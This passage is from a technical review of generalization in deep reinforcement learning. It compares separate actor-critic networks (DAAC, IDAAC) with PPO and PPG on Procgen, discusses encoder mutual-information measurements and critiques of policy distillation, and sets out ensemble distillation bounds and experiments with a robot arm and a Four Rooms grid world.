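| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 16.4 / 14.3 | 22.5 / 20.7 | 24.6 / 23.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 49.6 / 47.2 | 38.0 / 36.4 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
| Ninja | 7.3 / 5.9 | 8.9 / 6.6 | 8.8 / 6.8 | 8.9 / 6.8 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.5 | 9.0 / 5.1 | 6.6 / 5.5 | 6.4 / 5.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 / 2.5 | 7.4 / 2.8 | 5.2 / 3.3 | 4.5 / 3.5 |

DAAC had a smaller generalization gap than PPO in 12 of the 16 games, while PPG had a larger one in 13. We would expect this if value gradients encourage memorization. In Maze, though, the gap shrank from 3.6 points to 1.1 only because DAAC scored lower on the training levels, and its score on new mazes was the same as PPO's. In Ninja, the game that motivated the approach, DAAC's gap was larger than PPO's, and its scores were almost identical to PPG's.

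DAAC and IDAAC scored higher than PPO on new Heist levels, but none of these agents seems to have learned much about Heist that carries over to new levels. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) reports that an agent pressing buttons at random averaged 3.15 on new Heist levels, between PPO's 2.5 and IDAAC's 3.5. The comparison is rough because the levels and test code differed from Raileanu and Fergus's.

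Keshari also found that DAAC's released code, like most Procgen code, samples each test action from the policy's probabilities by default. In Miner, a digging game, the same PPO agents averaged 5.93 on new levels when they sampled their actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one, compared with 1.17 for random play. Scores from studies that used different rules for choosing actions are therefore not comparable.

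Later methods have surpassed the 2021 scores. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reported that DCPG and an extension of it generalized better on Procgen than earlier model-free methods. Both use a single shared encoder, so an agent can generalize well without separate encoders. But *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) still uses DAAC for an agent that picks optimization algorithms, on the grounds that a shared encoder would overfit to the training problems.

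### What the ablations separate

DAAC differs from PPO in several ways, so Raileanu and Fergus tested two intermediate agents with five runs each. DVAC has DAAC's separate value network, but its policy network predicts values instead of advantages. AAC has PPO's single network with an advantage head added, so both value and advantage gradients reach the encoder. DAAC beat both agents on most games, on both training and new levels. In Maze and CaveFlyer, all the agents did about equally well.

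DVAC's lower scores show that DAAC's gain does not come only from a better critic, because DVAC has the same kind of critic. AAC's lower scores suggest that predicting advantages does not protect an encoder that also receives value gradients. This second comparison is less controlled, because AAC is a modification of PPO and presumably makes the same number of passes for the policy and the value function, whereas DAAC trains its critic much more.

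Neither ablation includes separate networks trained on DAAC's schedule without an extra head. Garcin and colleagues later ran that comparison and found that adding an advantage head to their separate PPO agent, with the same weight of 0.25, made no noticeable difference to its scores. Keeping value gradients out of the policy network and training the two networks on different schedules therefore seem to matter more to DAAC than predicting advantages.

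Raileanu and Fergus also tested for level cues directly. In each of three games (Ninja, Jumper and Climber), they took 1,000 observations from 20 training levels and gave each observation ten different backgrounds. The features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less with the background than those of PPO and PPG, but the action probabilities of all four agents changed by similar amounts. This may be partly because several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect, so probabilities can shift between them without changing what the agent does. The test therefore shows that separation makes the encoder less sensitive to backgrounds, but not whether it also makes the policy's behavior less sensitive.

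### What the separate encoders contain

Garcin and colleagues measured how much information about the level, the value and the dynamics each encoder's features contained at the end of training, and averaged the results over the 16 Procgen games. The separate actor's encoder had 20% less information about the level than a shared PPO agent's encoder, and the separate critic's encoder had 35% more. The table shows how much of the level information in the observations each encoder kept.

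| Algorithm | Shared encoder | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65% | 52% | 88% |
| PPG | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| DCPG | 78% | 76% | 82% |

In PPO, using separate networks for the policy and value function reduces the level information in the actor, as the value-target explanation predicts. In PPG, a separate network slightly raised it, and in DCPG it made no clear difference. PPG and DCPG both still train the actor's features on value, so removing value gradients seems to matter, and a second network alone does not help.

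The actor and critic also specialized in other ways. Compared with a shared encoder's features, the actor's features at two successive steps made it easier to identify which action the agent had taken (an increase of 23%), while the critic's made it much harder (a decrease of 48%). Successive features shared 324% more information in the critic and 96% less in the actor, so the critic's features were far more informative about what came next. The drop in the actor resembles the assembly-line example, where an ideal actor's feature for one part carries no information about the next part.

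Size is not the main reason separate networks score better. They have about twice as many parameters as a shared network, but when Garcin and colleagues tested networks of 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters, the separate agent outscored a shared agent with four times as many.

The training schedule is harder to dismiss. The separate actor made one pass over each batch, the shared encoder three, and the separate critic nine. Garcin and colleagues attribute the large amount of level information in PPG's actor mainly to additional gradient updates. By the same reasoning, part of the 20% fall may come from training the actor less, and part of the 35% rise from training the critic more. Testing a shared agent trained with one pass, or a separate agent with three passes for each network, would help settle this.

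Tests of extra training objectives on the actor support the idea that value is an especially rich source of level information. MICo, which arranges features by differences in value, raised the share of level information in the separate PPO actor from 52% to 85%. Predicting how the game changes from step to step raised it to 61%, while data augmentation (54%) and advantage prediction (53%) left it nearly unchanged.

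In PPG, advantage prediction lowered the share from 76% to 63%, as large a drop as separating PPO's encoders produced, but scores did not noticeably improve. Having less level information in the actor therefore does not guarantee better play on new levels.

### How far to trust the measurements

To estimate mutual information, Garcin and colleagues used a method based on nearest neighbors. They sampled 4,096 time steps from each trained agent's episodes on the training levels, or about 20 per level. For each sample, the method finds the third-closest sample from the same level, then counts how many samples from any level lie at least that close. If $N$ is the total number of samples, $N_L$ the number from the same level, $k = 3$ and $m$ the count, the estimate is

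$$I(Z;L) \approx \psi(N) - \langle\psi(N_L)\rangle + \psi(k) - \langle\psi(m)\rangle,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a natural logarithm, and the angle brackets are averages over samples. If the closest samples always come from the same level, $m = 3$ and the estimate is about 5.3 nats, the maximum for 200 levels. If 30 samples typically lie that close, it falls to about 2.9.

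The method measures how tightly the features cluster by level, which may be quite different from how much level information a policy head can extract from them. Suppose one feature identifies the level perfectly but varies by only 0.01, while all the others vary by about 1. That feature hardly affects the distances, so it contributes little to the estimate, but the policy head could still use it fully by giving it a large weight. Frames from the same part of an episode also look alike, which can make features cluster by level even in an encoder that has learned no special cue. Garcin and colleagues excluded every other time step from their sample, and report that changing $k$ or the measure of distance made little difference, but neither precaution addresses either problem.

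Estimates for the images themselves are even less reliable. Features cannot contain more information than the observation they come from, but the estimate for the features was sometimes higher, so Garcin and colleagues capped the ratio at 100%. The 96% fall in the information shared by successive actor features is also hard to reconcile with the 52% figure. The level stays the same from one step to the next, so if the features partly identify it at both steps, they must share that much information. The method probably underestimates the information shared by two long lists of numbers when it has only a few thousand samples.

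The comparison between encoders is more trustworthy than any single percentage, since many of these errors should affect all encoders similarly. A difference as large as 52% versus 88% is unlikely to be an artifact.

### Value information without value gradients

Surprisingly, the separate PPO actor had 37% more information about value than the shared encoder, although no value gradient reached the actor. The critic influenced the actor only through the advantages.

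Garcin and colleagues consider two explanations. One is biased data collection, in which the critic's advantages steer the policy toward situations that are informative about value, so the actor's observations already contain more of this information. The other is hidden transfer, in which training on advantages causes the actor's encoder to extract the same information as the critic's.

To tell them apart, they divided the value information in the features by the value information in the observations:

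$$C(Z_A;V) = \min\left(\frac{I(Z_A;V)}{I(O;V)},\ 1\right).$$

Hidden transfer should raise this fraction, which Garcin and colleagues call compression efficiency, while biased data should not change it. It was 89% in the shared encoder and 90% in the separate actor, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points. But the observations did contain more value information when the networks were separate. Garcin and colleagues conclude that this appears to disprove hidden transfer, at least in PPO.

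The test shows more convincingly that any hidden transfer is small than that there is none. An encoder that already extracts 89% of the value information can improve by at most 12%, so hidden transfer could not explain most of a 37% increase. A small amount of transfer would be hard to detect with these standard errors.

Their results for level information are less favorable to their conclusion. When they applied MICo only to the critic, the share of level information in the actor rose from 52% to 60%, a difference of about two standard errors. The policy does not choose which level it plays, and the level information in the observations did not vary significantly, so the actor's encoder apparently kept more of the level information it received. This looks more like hidden transfer than biased data.

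A more capable agent reaches more of each level and collects more varied rewards, which by itself makes its observations more informative about value. Separate PPO was the better agent, so its observations could have changed without any bias from the critic. But competence can't explain why applying MICo to the critic in most cases increased the value information in the observations and lowered the agent's scores. Adding advantage prediction to the actor as well reduced that information again, and scores rose sharply. The critic's training objective evidently does affect what the agent later observes. Running both actors' encoders on the same recorded observations would show directly how much of the increase comes from the data.

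### How a critic's knowledge of levels reaches the actor

The critic's knowledge of levels can also help the policy through the advantages. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, with an easy level and a hard one that look the same to the critic at some point. Two actions are worth 1 and 0.9 in the easy level, and 0.2 and 0 in the hard one, so the first action is better in both. A critic that cannot tell the levels apart predicts about 0.6, the average value of the better action. The worse action then gets an advantage of +0.3 in the easy level, and the better action gets −0.4 in the hard one. These errors cancel on average for a fixed policy, but each individual update pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and the updated policy then collects the next data.

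Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give the critic the current level's identity. On Procgen, the actor and critic shared an encoder, and each of the 200 training levels had its own value head. The average score on new levels rose by 40.8%, although value gradients still reached the shared encoder. Liu and colleagues trained on a mixture of easy and hard levels and tested the agent by always taking its most probable action, so their scores are not comparable with DAAC's. In Heist and Miner, both the original and the modified agent scored below 1 on new levels, which is probably worse than random play.

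One possible reason for the improvement is that the encoder no longer had to identify the level, because the value heads already had that information. This is untested, because Liu and colleagues did not measure level information. But it can't be the only reason. In BipedalWalker, a simulated walking task, the actor and critic already had separate encoders, and giving each terrain its own value head still raised the average return on new terrains from 90.7 to 190.4. When the actor also received the terrain's index, returns collapsed on both familiar and new terrains.

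This suggests that the critic should have access to level information but the actor should not need it. Separate networks partly achieve this by moving much of that information into the critic, where it can make the advantages more accurate. In Garcin and colleagues' experiments, however, the actor still kept about half of the level information in its observations. An actor trained on 200 repeating levels can benefit from recognizing them even without value gradients, as the running jumps in CoinRun illustrate. The critic also still influences the actor, because its predictions determine which actions training reinforces and therefore which states the agent visits next.

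## Distilling a trained policy into a fresh network

Policy distillation works on an agent that has already finished training, whereas a designer has to choose separate networks before training starts. A fresh student network learns to reproduce the teacher's action probabilities, as in ITER, but unlike ITER's student, it never has to predict value.

*Policy Distillation* (2015) used distillation to compress Q-learning agents into smaller networks and to teach one network several games. Some students scored higher than their teachers, which the paper presents as evidence that distillation acts as regularization. Lyle and colleagues tested distillation as a remedy for the memorization they attribute to TD learning.

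### Matching action probabilities

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an agent with PPO and freeze it. This is the teacher.
2. Let the teacher play the training levels and store the observations.
3. Create a student network with random weights.
4. For each batch of stored observations, compute both networks' action probabilities and update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
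5. Test the student on new levels.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of action probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero if $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise. With $\pi_S$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the student minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\right) - \lambda H\left(\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right],$$

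where the entropy $H$ rewards the student for keeping some randomness. (The published formula has a plus sign before the entropy term, but the appendix describes it as a bonus.)

Suppose the teacher goes right with probability 0.8 and left with probability 0.2. The table compares three students, leaving out the entropy bonus.

| Student: right / left | KL(student ‖ teacher) | KL(teacher ‖ student) |
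|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Lyle and colleagues put the student policy first in the KL divergence, which gives an overconfident student a lower loss than an undecided one. Igl and colleagues put the teacher first in ITER, which reverses that ranking. The order matters only if the student cannot fit every state exactly, in which case the student-first loss tends to produce a sharper policy. For example, a student might be unable to tell apart two states where the teacher moves right 90% and 50% of the time. Its loss is lowest when it moves right 75% of the time with the student first, and 70% with the teacher first.

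### Copying actions or values instead

A student can also learn from the teacher's actions alone, through behavior cloning. For each state $s$, it receives the action $a$ the teacher took and minimizes $-\ln \pi_S(a \mid s) - \lambda H(\pi_S)$. If the teacher goes right 80% of the time in a state that recurs often, the student still learns to do so 80% of the time. But if a screen appears only once, the student gets a single action as its label and cannot learn that the teacher also gave other actions some probability.

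In Q-value distillation, the student instead reproduces the teacher's predicted value for every action:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \left(Q_S(s,a) - Q_T(s,a)\right)^2\right].$$

The targets are fixed and the student does no bootstrapping of its own, but it still has to predict value. In the Ninja example, a student that cannot tell the two opening screens apart has a mean squared error of about 0.016 for each action value. Waiting for one step is worth about 0.01 less than moving right, so a student that can distinguish the levels but not the values of the two actions has an error of only about 0.00002. In Q-value distillation, recognizing the level therefore reduces the loss hundreds of times more than learning which action is better. In behavior cloning, the label on both screens is "right", so recognizing the level does not reduce the loss.

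Comparing the two kinds of student therefore helps to separate the explanations. If value targets cause the memorization, students that copy actions should do much better than the other kind. If the cause is bootstrapping or targets that change during training, both kinds should improve on the teacher.

### Robustness on Atari

Lyle and colleagues made this comparison on four Atari games. Each teacher was a Q-learning agent trained on 50 million frames. The students learned from up to a million stored transitions, which the teacher kept replenishing. The students made as many updates as an agent normally would in 10 million frames.

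The experimenters measured each network's score on the original game and its robustness to noise, meaning whether it still chose the same action after they added random noise to the screen. They also blended two screens into one and checked whether the network chose an action it had chosen for either original screen.

Students that copied actions matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games. Both kinds of student were more consistent than the teacher under noise and blending, and those that copied actions were the most robust. Lyle and colleagues published these results only as plots, without exact figures.

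The results seem at first to support both sides. The students that copied values improved even though they still had to predict value, so some improvement was possible without removing value prediction. Copying actions helped more, as the value-target explanation predicts.

That additional advantage, however, may come from robustness to noise rather than better features. A network that predicts values picks an action by comparing numbers that can be nearly equal. In the Ninja example, the two actions' values differ by 0.01, so noise that shifts one prediction by 0.02 can change the choice. A network that copies actions learns to give the teacher's choice nearly all the probability, so the same amount of noise could be less likely to change its choice. The comparison between the teacher and the students that copied its values is fairer in this respect, since both choose actions by comparing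 values.

A blend of two screens also never occurs during play. A network that always chose the same action would get a perfect score on both consistency tests.

In Lyle and colleagues' appendix experiments on update rank, students that learned the values of all actions scored much higher than those that learned only the value of the action taken. Every student's update rank started well below the teacher's but rose during distillation, even when the targets were the frozen teacher's values. So bootstrapping and changing targets cannot be the only reasons a network comes to treat states separately.

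### Scores on new Procgen levels

For Procgen, Lyle and colleagues distilled the same PPO agents whose update rank they had measured. These agents had trained on only ten levels per game. The students learned to match their teachers' action probabilities. In the plots, they clearly outperform the teachers on new levels in five of the 16 games: BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. The gains were weaker or absent in the other games. Lyle and colleagues again provide plots but no table of scores.

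The paper concludes that distillation consistently matches or improves on the teacher's generalization gap. Lyle's thesis is more cautious, reporting that distillation slightly reduced the gap in most games, with Maze as the notable exception, and had mixed effects in games with larger gaps. According to the thesis, students only slightly outperformed their teachers on new levels in BigFish and CaveFlyer, two of the five successes, and in Jumper and StarPilot.

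The thesis reports that Lyle used Procgen's hard mode and stopped distillation after 50 million steps in most games. In Maze, Miner and Ninja, the students had not yet caught up with their teachers on the training levels, so Lyle extended distillation to 90 million steps. No student showed the rise and then fall in performance that occurs in classic overfitting.

In two games, the teacher had almost no generalization gap, and the student scored higher than the teacher on both training and new levels. Lyle takes this as a sign that memorization had limited PPO's performance even on the training levels. But a student that copied its teacher exactly could not outscore it on those levels, so the student must have behaved differently.

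One possibility is that the student acted less randomly. If both networks sampled their test actions, as most Procgen code does by default, a less random policy could score differently without better features. In BossFight, Keshari's PPO agents averaged 1.36 points on new levels when they sampled their actions and 2.28 when they always took the most probable one, which helped in five of six runs. BossFight is also one of the five games in which distillation clearly helped, and the student-first KL loss favors less random policies where the fit is imperfect. Measuring the entropy of both policies, or testing both networks with each way of choosing actions, would show whether this matters.

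The results by game give some support to Lyle and colleagues' theory about TD learning. Frequent rewards make early TD targets rougher, so the theory predicts the most harm, and the most room for improvement, in games that have them. In six of the 16 Procgen games, including Ninja, Maze and Heist, the only reward comes at the end of the level, and none of the six is among the five clear successes. If the five had been drawn at random, the chance of this would be about 6%. However, five games with several rewards per level showed no clear gain, and the thesis reports a slight one in Jumper, which has a single reward.

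The pattern fits less well with the idea that distillation works by removing level cues. Garcin and colleagues found the level easiest to identify from PPO's features in Heist, Maze and Jumper, but distillation did little in those games. Another explanation for the uneven results, from Lyle, is that distillation may help a network generalize between screens from the training levels, which is useful on new levels only if they look enough like the old ones.

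### What changes between teacher and student

Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of TD gradients and to the fixed targets. But several other things change when a fresh network learns from a finished agent. The table lists each one with an experiment that would isolate it.

| Difference | PPO teacher | Student | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gradients | Reach the shared encoder | None | Distill a teacher trained without a critic |
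| Targets | Change throughout training | Fixed | Let a fresh student follow a series of saved teachers |
| Starting weights | Shaped by earlier training | Random | Train an old network on the same targets |
| Labels | One sampled action and a noisy advantage | A probability for every action | Use only the teacher's most probable action |
| Data | From an improving policy | From the finished policy | Replay the teacher's old experience in its original order, with final labels |
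| Amount of training | Full run | Set separately | Match the number of updates |

The published Procgen comparison changes at least the first five together, so we can't attribute the gain to any one of them. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the theory about TD learning "only indirectly explains" why distillation helps, and that the explanation based on fixed targets lacks solid theoretical justification.

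In one of their experiments, all these changes together brought no benefit. They trained a PPO agent on Four Rooms, a grid world in which the agent must find a goal in one of four connected rooms. On new layouts, this teacher scored 0.74, while single students trained on one of the distillation datasets averaged 0.72. The teacher had trained from unusually varied starting positions, so it may have had less memorization to correct, but the result shows that a fresh network and fixed targets do not guarantee an improvement.

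ITER's students still learned from bootstrapped targets, so distillation can provide some of its benefit without removing TD gradients. Igl and colleagues' fresh image classifiers recovered with only the teacher's most likely class as a label, so they did not need softer labels. The original classifiers did not recover when trained on fixed, correct labels, so fixed targets were not enough. The fresh weights are therefore the likely cause of the recovery, at least for image classifiers trained at a constant learning rate.

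Softer labels may still contribute in reinforcement learning. According to research that Igl and colleagues cite, copying a teacher of the same size helps because the teacher's full set of probabilities is easier to predict than the original labels.

Distilling a teacher trained without a critic, for example by REINFORCE, would test the role of value learning. If its student improved as much as a PPO agent's student, value gradients would not be needed to explain the gain. However, policy learning without a critic is noisy, and a student can learn little from a teacher that plays badly. A practical alternative is to distill the actor from an agent with separate policy and value networks, since the actor's encoder never received value gradients. Its advantage estimates still come from a bootstrapped critic, so this experiment would test whether value gradients harm the encoder but not whether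 bootstrapping affects the policy in other ways.

Training the old network on the same targets is not a useful control because that network already produces exactly those action probabilities. Its KL loss starts at zero, so only the small entropy bonus can change its weights. A workable control needs two PPO agents, A and B, trained on the same levels from different random weights. The experimenter freezes B and distills it into a fresh network and into a copy of A, using the same data, labels and loss, so that only the starting weights differ. If the fresh network generalizes better than the copy of A, A's training history must have harmed the copy. If the two do equally well and both beat B, fixed targets without value gradients are enough to improve generalization.

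One way to isolate the effect of changing targets is to distill successive checkpoints of B into one student and only the final B into another. Both students would start from the same random weights and use the same stored observations, and neither would learn values.

### What a student can inherit

Distillation removes the teacher's features but keeps its behavior on the stored observations. If the teacher acts on a level cue, the labels contain that behavior, and the student needs the cue to reproduce it.

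Suppose two screens differ only in the background. With a black background, the teacher has learned that a running jump lands safely, and it jumps 95% of the time. With a blue background, the jump ends in an unseen pit, and it jumps 5% of the time. A student that ignores the background does best by jumping half the time, which leaves a KL loss of 0.83. A student that uses the background can bring the loss to zero, so distillation teaches the student the rule the teacher memorized.

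Distilling the policy does not train the student to keep cues that the teacher used only to predict value. If the teacher goes right with the same probability on both Ninja opening screens, encoding the level's length does not help the student match the teacher's policy. Distillation can remove cues that came from value learning and never affected behavior, but it preserves the shortcuts that earned the teacher reward on familiar levels. A teacher trained on ten levels may have many such shortcuts.

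The teacher's action probabilities can carry more level-specific information than its actions do. If the teacher goes right 95% of the time on one screen and 85% on the other, right is the most probable action on both, but a student that ignores the background has a loss of at least 0.015. This is a weak incentive to use the background compared with 0.83, and it disappears if the student learns only the most probable action. Preferences between equivalent actions can also carry level-specific information. Keshari found that Procgen games have between 4 and 11 actions that differ in effect, and that 32% to 66% of the randomness in PPO's policies was between actions with identical effects. If the teacher's choice between two such actions varies with the background, the KL loss still penalizes a student that doesn't copy the variation, even though copying it makes no difference to play.

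*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the demonstrator's knowledge matters. People played 200 levels of Maze and Heist, recording 20 attempts at each. Some saw the whole screen, while others saw only the area around their character. The networks trained on these recordings saw the full screen in both cases, so only the demonstrations differed. Networks that copied the people with the restricted view did better on new levels.

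A player who sees the whole maze can walk straight to the cheese, while one who sees only nearby squares has to search, and searching is a strategy that works in any maze. Zisselman and colleagues also derive a bound on how far a copied policy falls short of the best possible one. Part of this bound grows with

$$\sqrt{I/m},$$

where $I$ is the information about the level that the demonstrator uses and $m$ is the number of demonstrated levels. Cutting that information to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many levels, provided that the demonstrator can still solve the task. The experiment does not show that level information in the labels is solely responsible, because players who search also visit more of each maze and so provide more varied observations. The demonstrators were also people rather than trained agents. Still, it shows that what a student learns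 depends on how its teacher solved the task, even when the student's own input stays the same.

Letting the student choose which states to visit would not remove inherited shortcuts. In this variant, the student plays and the teacher supplies action probabilities for the states the student reaches. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) found that students trained this way needed a third as many steps on average to recover the teacher's full performance. But the student sometimes reaches states the teacher rarely visited. The labels there depend on how well the teacher generalizes, and poor generalization is the weakness that distillation is supposed to correct.

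Using several teachers can make a shortcut harder to copy. In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a student learned to balance a pendulum from experts that had each trained on a different level. The student identified the relevant variables with only four levels, but it needed more before its scores on new levels reached the experts' average. A feature that helps predict one expert's actions may be useless for predicting another's, so a student with several teachers gains less by relying on it than a student with one.

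## Ensembles and more varied data in policy distillation

Lyle and colleagues argue that distillation helps because it removes TD gradients and changing targets. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that a student does well on new levels if its training data cover enough of the ways levels can differ, an explanation that does not involve value learning. It also helps to average the outputs of several students trained from different starting weights, known as an ensemble.

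### An arm at different angles

Their main example is a simulated robot arm with two joints that must move its hand to a target. Levels differ only in where the shoulder sits on a circle around the target. The standard version has four training levels, with the shoulder at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. In testing, the shoulder can be anywhere on the circle. The policy receives the coordinates of the shoulder, elbow and hand relative to the target, and outputs a torque for each joint. Rotating the whole scene changes the coordinates but not the best torques.

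A rotation is therefore a symmetry of this task, a change to the input that leaves the right answer the same. A policy is invariant to a rotation if it gives the same torques before and after it. All possible rotations form a group, $G$, meaning that combining two rotations or undoing one always gives another rotation. The four training rotations form a smaller group, $B$, inside $G$. The student is trained only on the rotations in $B$ but has to become invariant to all of $G$.

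The quantity $\kappa$ measures how well the training rotations cover the rest:

$$\kappa = \max_{g \in G}\,\min_{b \in B}\,\|g - b\|$$

The quantity $\kappa$ is the largest distance between any rotation $g$ that could come up in a test and the training rotation $b$ nearest to it. The distance between two rotations is the farthest apart they can send the same state of length 1. With $n$ evenly spaced training rotations, the worst test angle lies halfway between two neighboring ones, so $\kappa = 2\sin(90°/n)$. This is 1.41 for two rotations, 0.77 for four and 0.39 for eight.

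### The bound on the student's shortfall

Let $J^*$ be the best possible expected return on the test levels and $J_N$ the return of $N$ averaged students. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

$$J^* - J_N \le M\left(\kappa\, C_1 + \frac{C_2(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{N}}\right), \qquad M = \frac{L_R}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)\right)}.$$

The student's shortfall is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. One is small if the training levels cover the test levels well, and the other shrinks as the ensemble grows. $C_1$ depends on the network design and the training data, and $C_2$ also depends on how the students' starting weights vary. The three constants in $M$ describe smoothness. $L_R$ limits how much the reward can change when the state or action changes slightly, $L_T$ limits the change in the next state, and $L_\pi$ limits the change in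 the student's action.

The proof has five steps:

1. If the networks are extremely wide, the average of infinitely many trained students has a simple formula. It reproduces the teacher's action at every training state, and elsewhere it combines those actions according to the neural tangent kernel.
2. Rotating all the training states by a member of $B$ only puts them in a different order, and their labels stay the same. The average student is therefore exactly invariant to the training rotations. For any other rotation, the nearest training rotation is at most $\kappa$ away, so the output can change by at most $\kappa$ times a constant. This step comes from earlier work by Gerken and Kessel.
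3. Every state on the best route through a test level is a rotated copy of a training state with the same best action. The teacher's label for that training state is correct, so the average student is close to correct at the test state too.
4. A real ensemble has only $N$ members. Each member's output varies around the infinite average with some variance $\Sigma$, so the average of $N$ outputs has variance $\Sigma/N$. With 95% probability, its error is at most about $2\sqrt{\Sigma/N}$.
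5. Because rewards and dynamics are smooth, small errors in the action cost only a small amount of return. $M$ converts one into the other.

Step 4 bounds the error at a single state, but the theorem requires a bound on the average over many states. The probability of $1-\epsilon$ does not automatically apply to that average. Bounding the average error directly would fix this and keep the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate, with a different constant.

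The two terms represent different kinds of error. Suppose the correct torque at a new angle is 2, and the students' outputs there average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 students cuts the standard deviation to 0.05, but the result is still about 1.4. The remaining error of about 0.6 is common to all the students, and only better coverage can correct it.

### How far the assumptions hold

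The theorem assumes that $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)$ is below 1, which is very restrictive. If two nearby states stay as far apart after a step as they were before, $L_T$ is at least 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $L_\pi$ then has to be below about 0.01, so the student's action can hardly depend on the state. The teacher in the arm task switches the shoulder torque from −2 to 2 between consecutive steps, and no student could copy that switch and still satisfy the condition. Even when the condition holds, the bound can be very loose. For example, if $\gamma L_T(1+L_\pi)$ is 0.9, $M$ is 1,000 times $L_R$.

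Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too large to be informative in practice, and use the experiments to test whether the two recommendations they draw from it still hold. The table shows which assumptions are met by their two main tasks, the second of which is the Four Rooms grid world.

| Assumption | Arm | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Test levels are symmetric copies of training levels | Yes | No apparent symmetry |
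| Teacher is optimal on the training levels | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Networks are extremely wide | No, at most 64 units per layer | No |
| Rewards are smooth | No, a lump sum for reaching the target | No |
| The policy outputs a single number | No, two torques | No, three action probabilities |

The theorem also bounds only the student's shortfall. It holds even if the teacher is arbitrarily bad outside the training levels, but it does not imply that the teacher will be bad there. It therefore gives a reason why a student can generalize well, but not why an agent trained by reinforcement learning should generalize worse.

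### Results with the arm

Each result below is an average over 20 runs. Reaching the target earns 1 point, and getting closer to it earns a little more, so an average below 1 means the students missed the target in some tests.

| Training rotations | $\kappa$ | Students averaged | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
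| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Both recommendations worked. Coverage mattered more than averaging, since a single student trained on eight rotations beat an ensemble of 100 students trained on four. All students made the same number of passes over the data, so those with more rotations also made more updates. This is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.39 versus 1.11.

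The improvement from averaging did not follow the $1/\sqrt{N}$ term closely. Going from 1 to 10 students cuts that term by 68%, and going from 10 to 100 cuts it by another 22% of its original size, but the test return rose by 0.08 in the first step and 0.12 in the second. The term is part of an upper bound, which the actual shortfall doesn't have to match. The one-time bonus for reaching the target may also play a part, because a more accurate torque adds little to the return until the hand gets there.

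The teacher in this experiment was a handwritten rule, not a trained agent. It applied one pair of torques for 12 steps and another pair afterwards, whatever the angle of the arm. The rule works equally well at every rotation, so all the students generalized worse than their teacher. Training used no value function, bootstrapping or changing targets, yet single students trained on four rotations still had a gap of 0.39 between training and test returns, so narrow data alone can cause a generalization gap.

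However, this gap differs from the one in the Ninja example, where a network that links a black background to a short level has learned a false rule. Here, a network that has seen the arm at 0 and 90 degrees has to guess what to do at 45.

### More data from the same levels

Adding rotations requires adding levels, which a designer often cannot do. In a harder version of the task, each training level had its own random starting pose for the arm as well as its own rotation. A student trained on only one pose per rotation cannot distinguish which of the two determines the torques. In the theorem's terms, the group $B$ now contains only the rotation by zero degrees.

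Weltevrede and colleagues compared three datasets for a single student. The first contained the teacher's attempts at the four levels. The second added starts at each shoulder position with the arm in the poses from the other three levels, which made the data symmetric again. The third instead added the same number of starts with random poses.

| Data | Training return | Test return |
|---|---|---|
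| Four levels | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| With poses from the other levels | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| With random poses | 1.14 | 0.49 |

Random poses helped as much as poses chosen for symmetry, so the benefit does not depend on the exact group structure in the proof. Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that varied data is what matters in practice.

The gain is modest, and the extra starts could be counted as extra levels. The paper's appendix describes the symmetric dataset as essentially 16 training levels instead of four. However, the arm can move between poses, so an agent could reach the additional ones without leaving its four levels. The experiment also used a teacher that a designer would not usually have. It was trained on the full range of rotations and poses, so its labels for the new starts were close to optimal.

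### Four Rooms

Four Rooms is closer to the setting of the Procgen studies. The layouts differ in the positions of the doorways, the goal and the agent, and the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. The teachers were 20 PPO agents, each trained for 8 million steps on 200 layouts with Explore-Go's exploratory starts. Weltevrede and colleagues tested the policies on 200 new layouts, where each policy always took its most probable action. Teachers and students both did this, so less random behavior cannot explain a student's advantage here, although it might in the Procgen experiments.

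For each teacher, they built three datasets of 500,000 states:

- The **Teacher** dataset contains the states that the teacher visits from the normal starting positions.
- The **Explore-Go** dataset also contains only states that the teacher visits, but an exploring agent first moves it up to 50 steps away from the normal start.
- The **Mixed** dataset takes half its states from the teacher's normal episodes and half from an exploring agent that ignores rewards.

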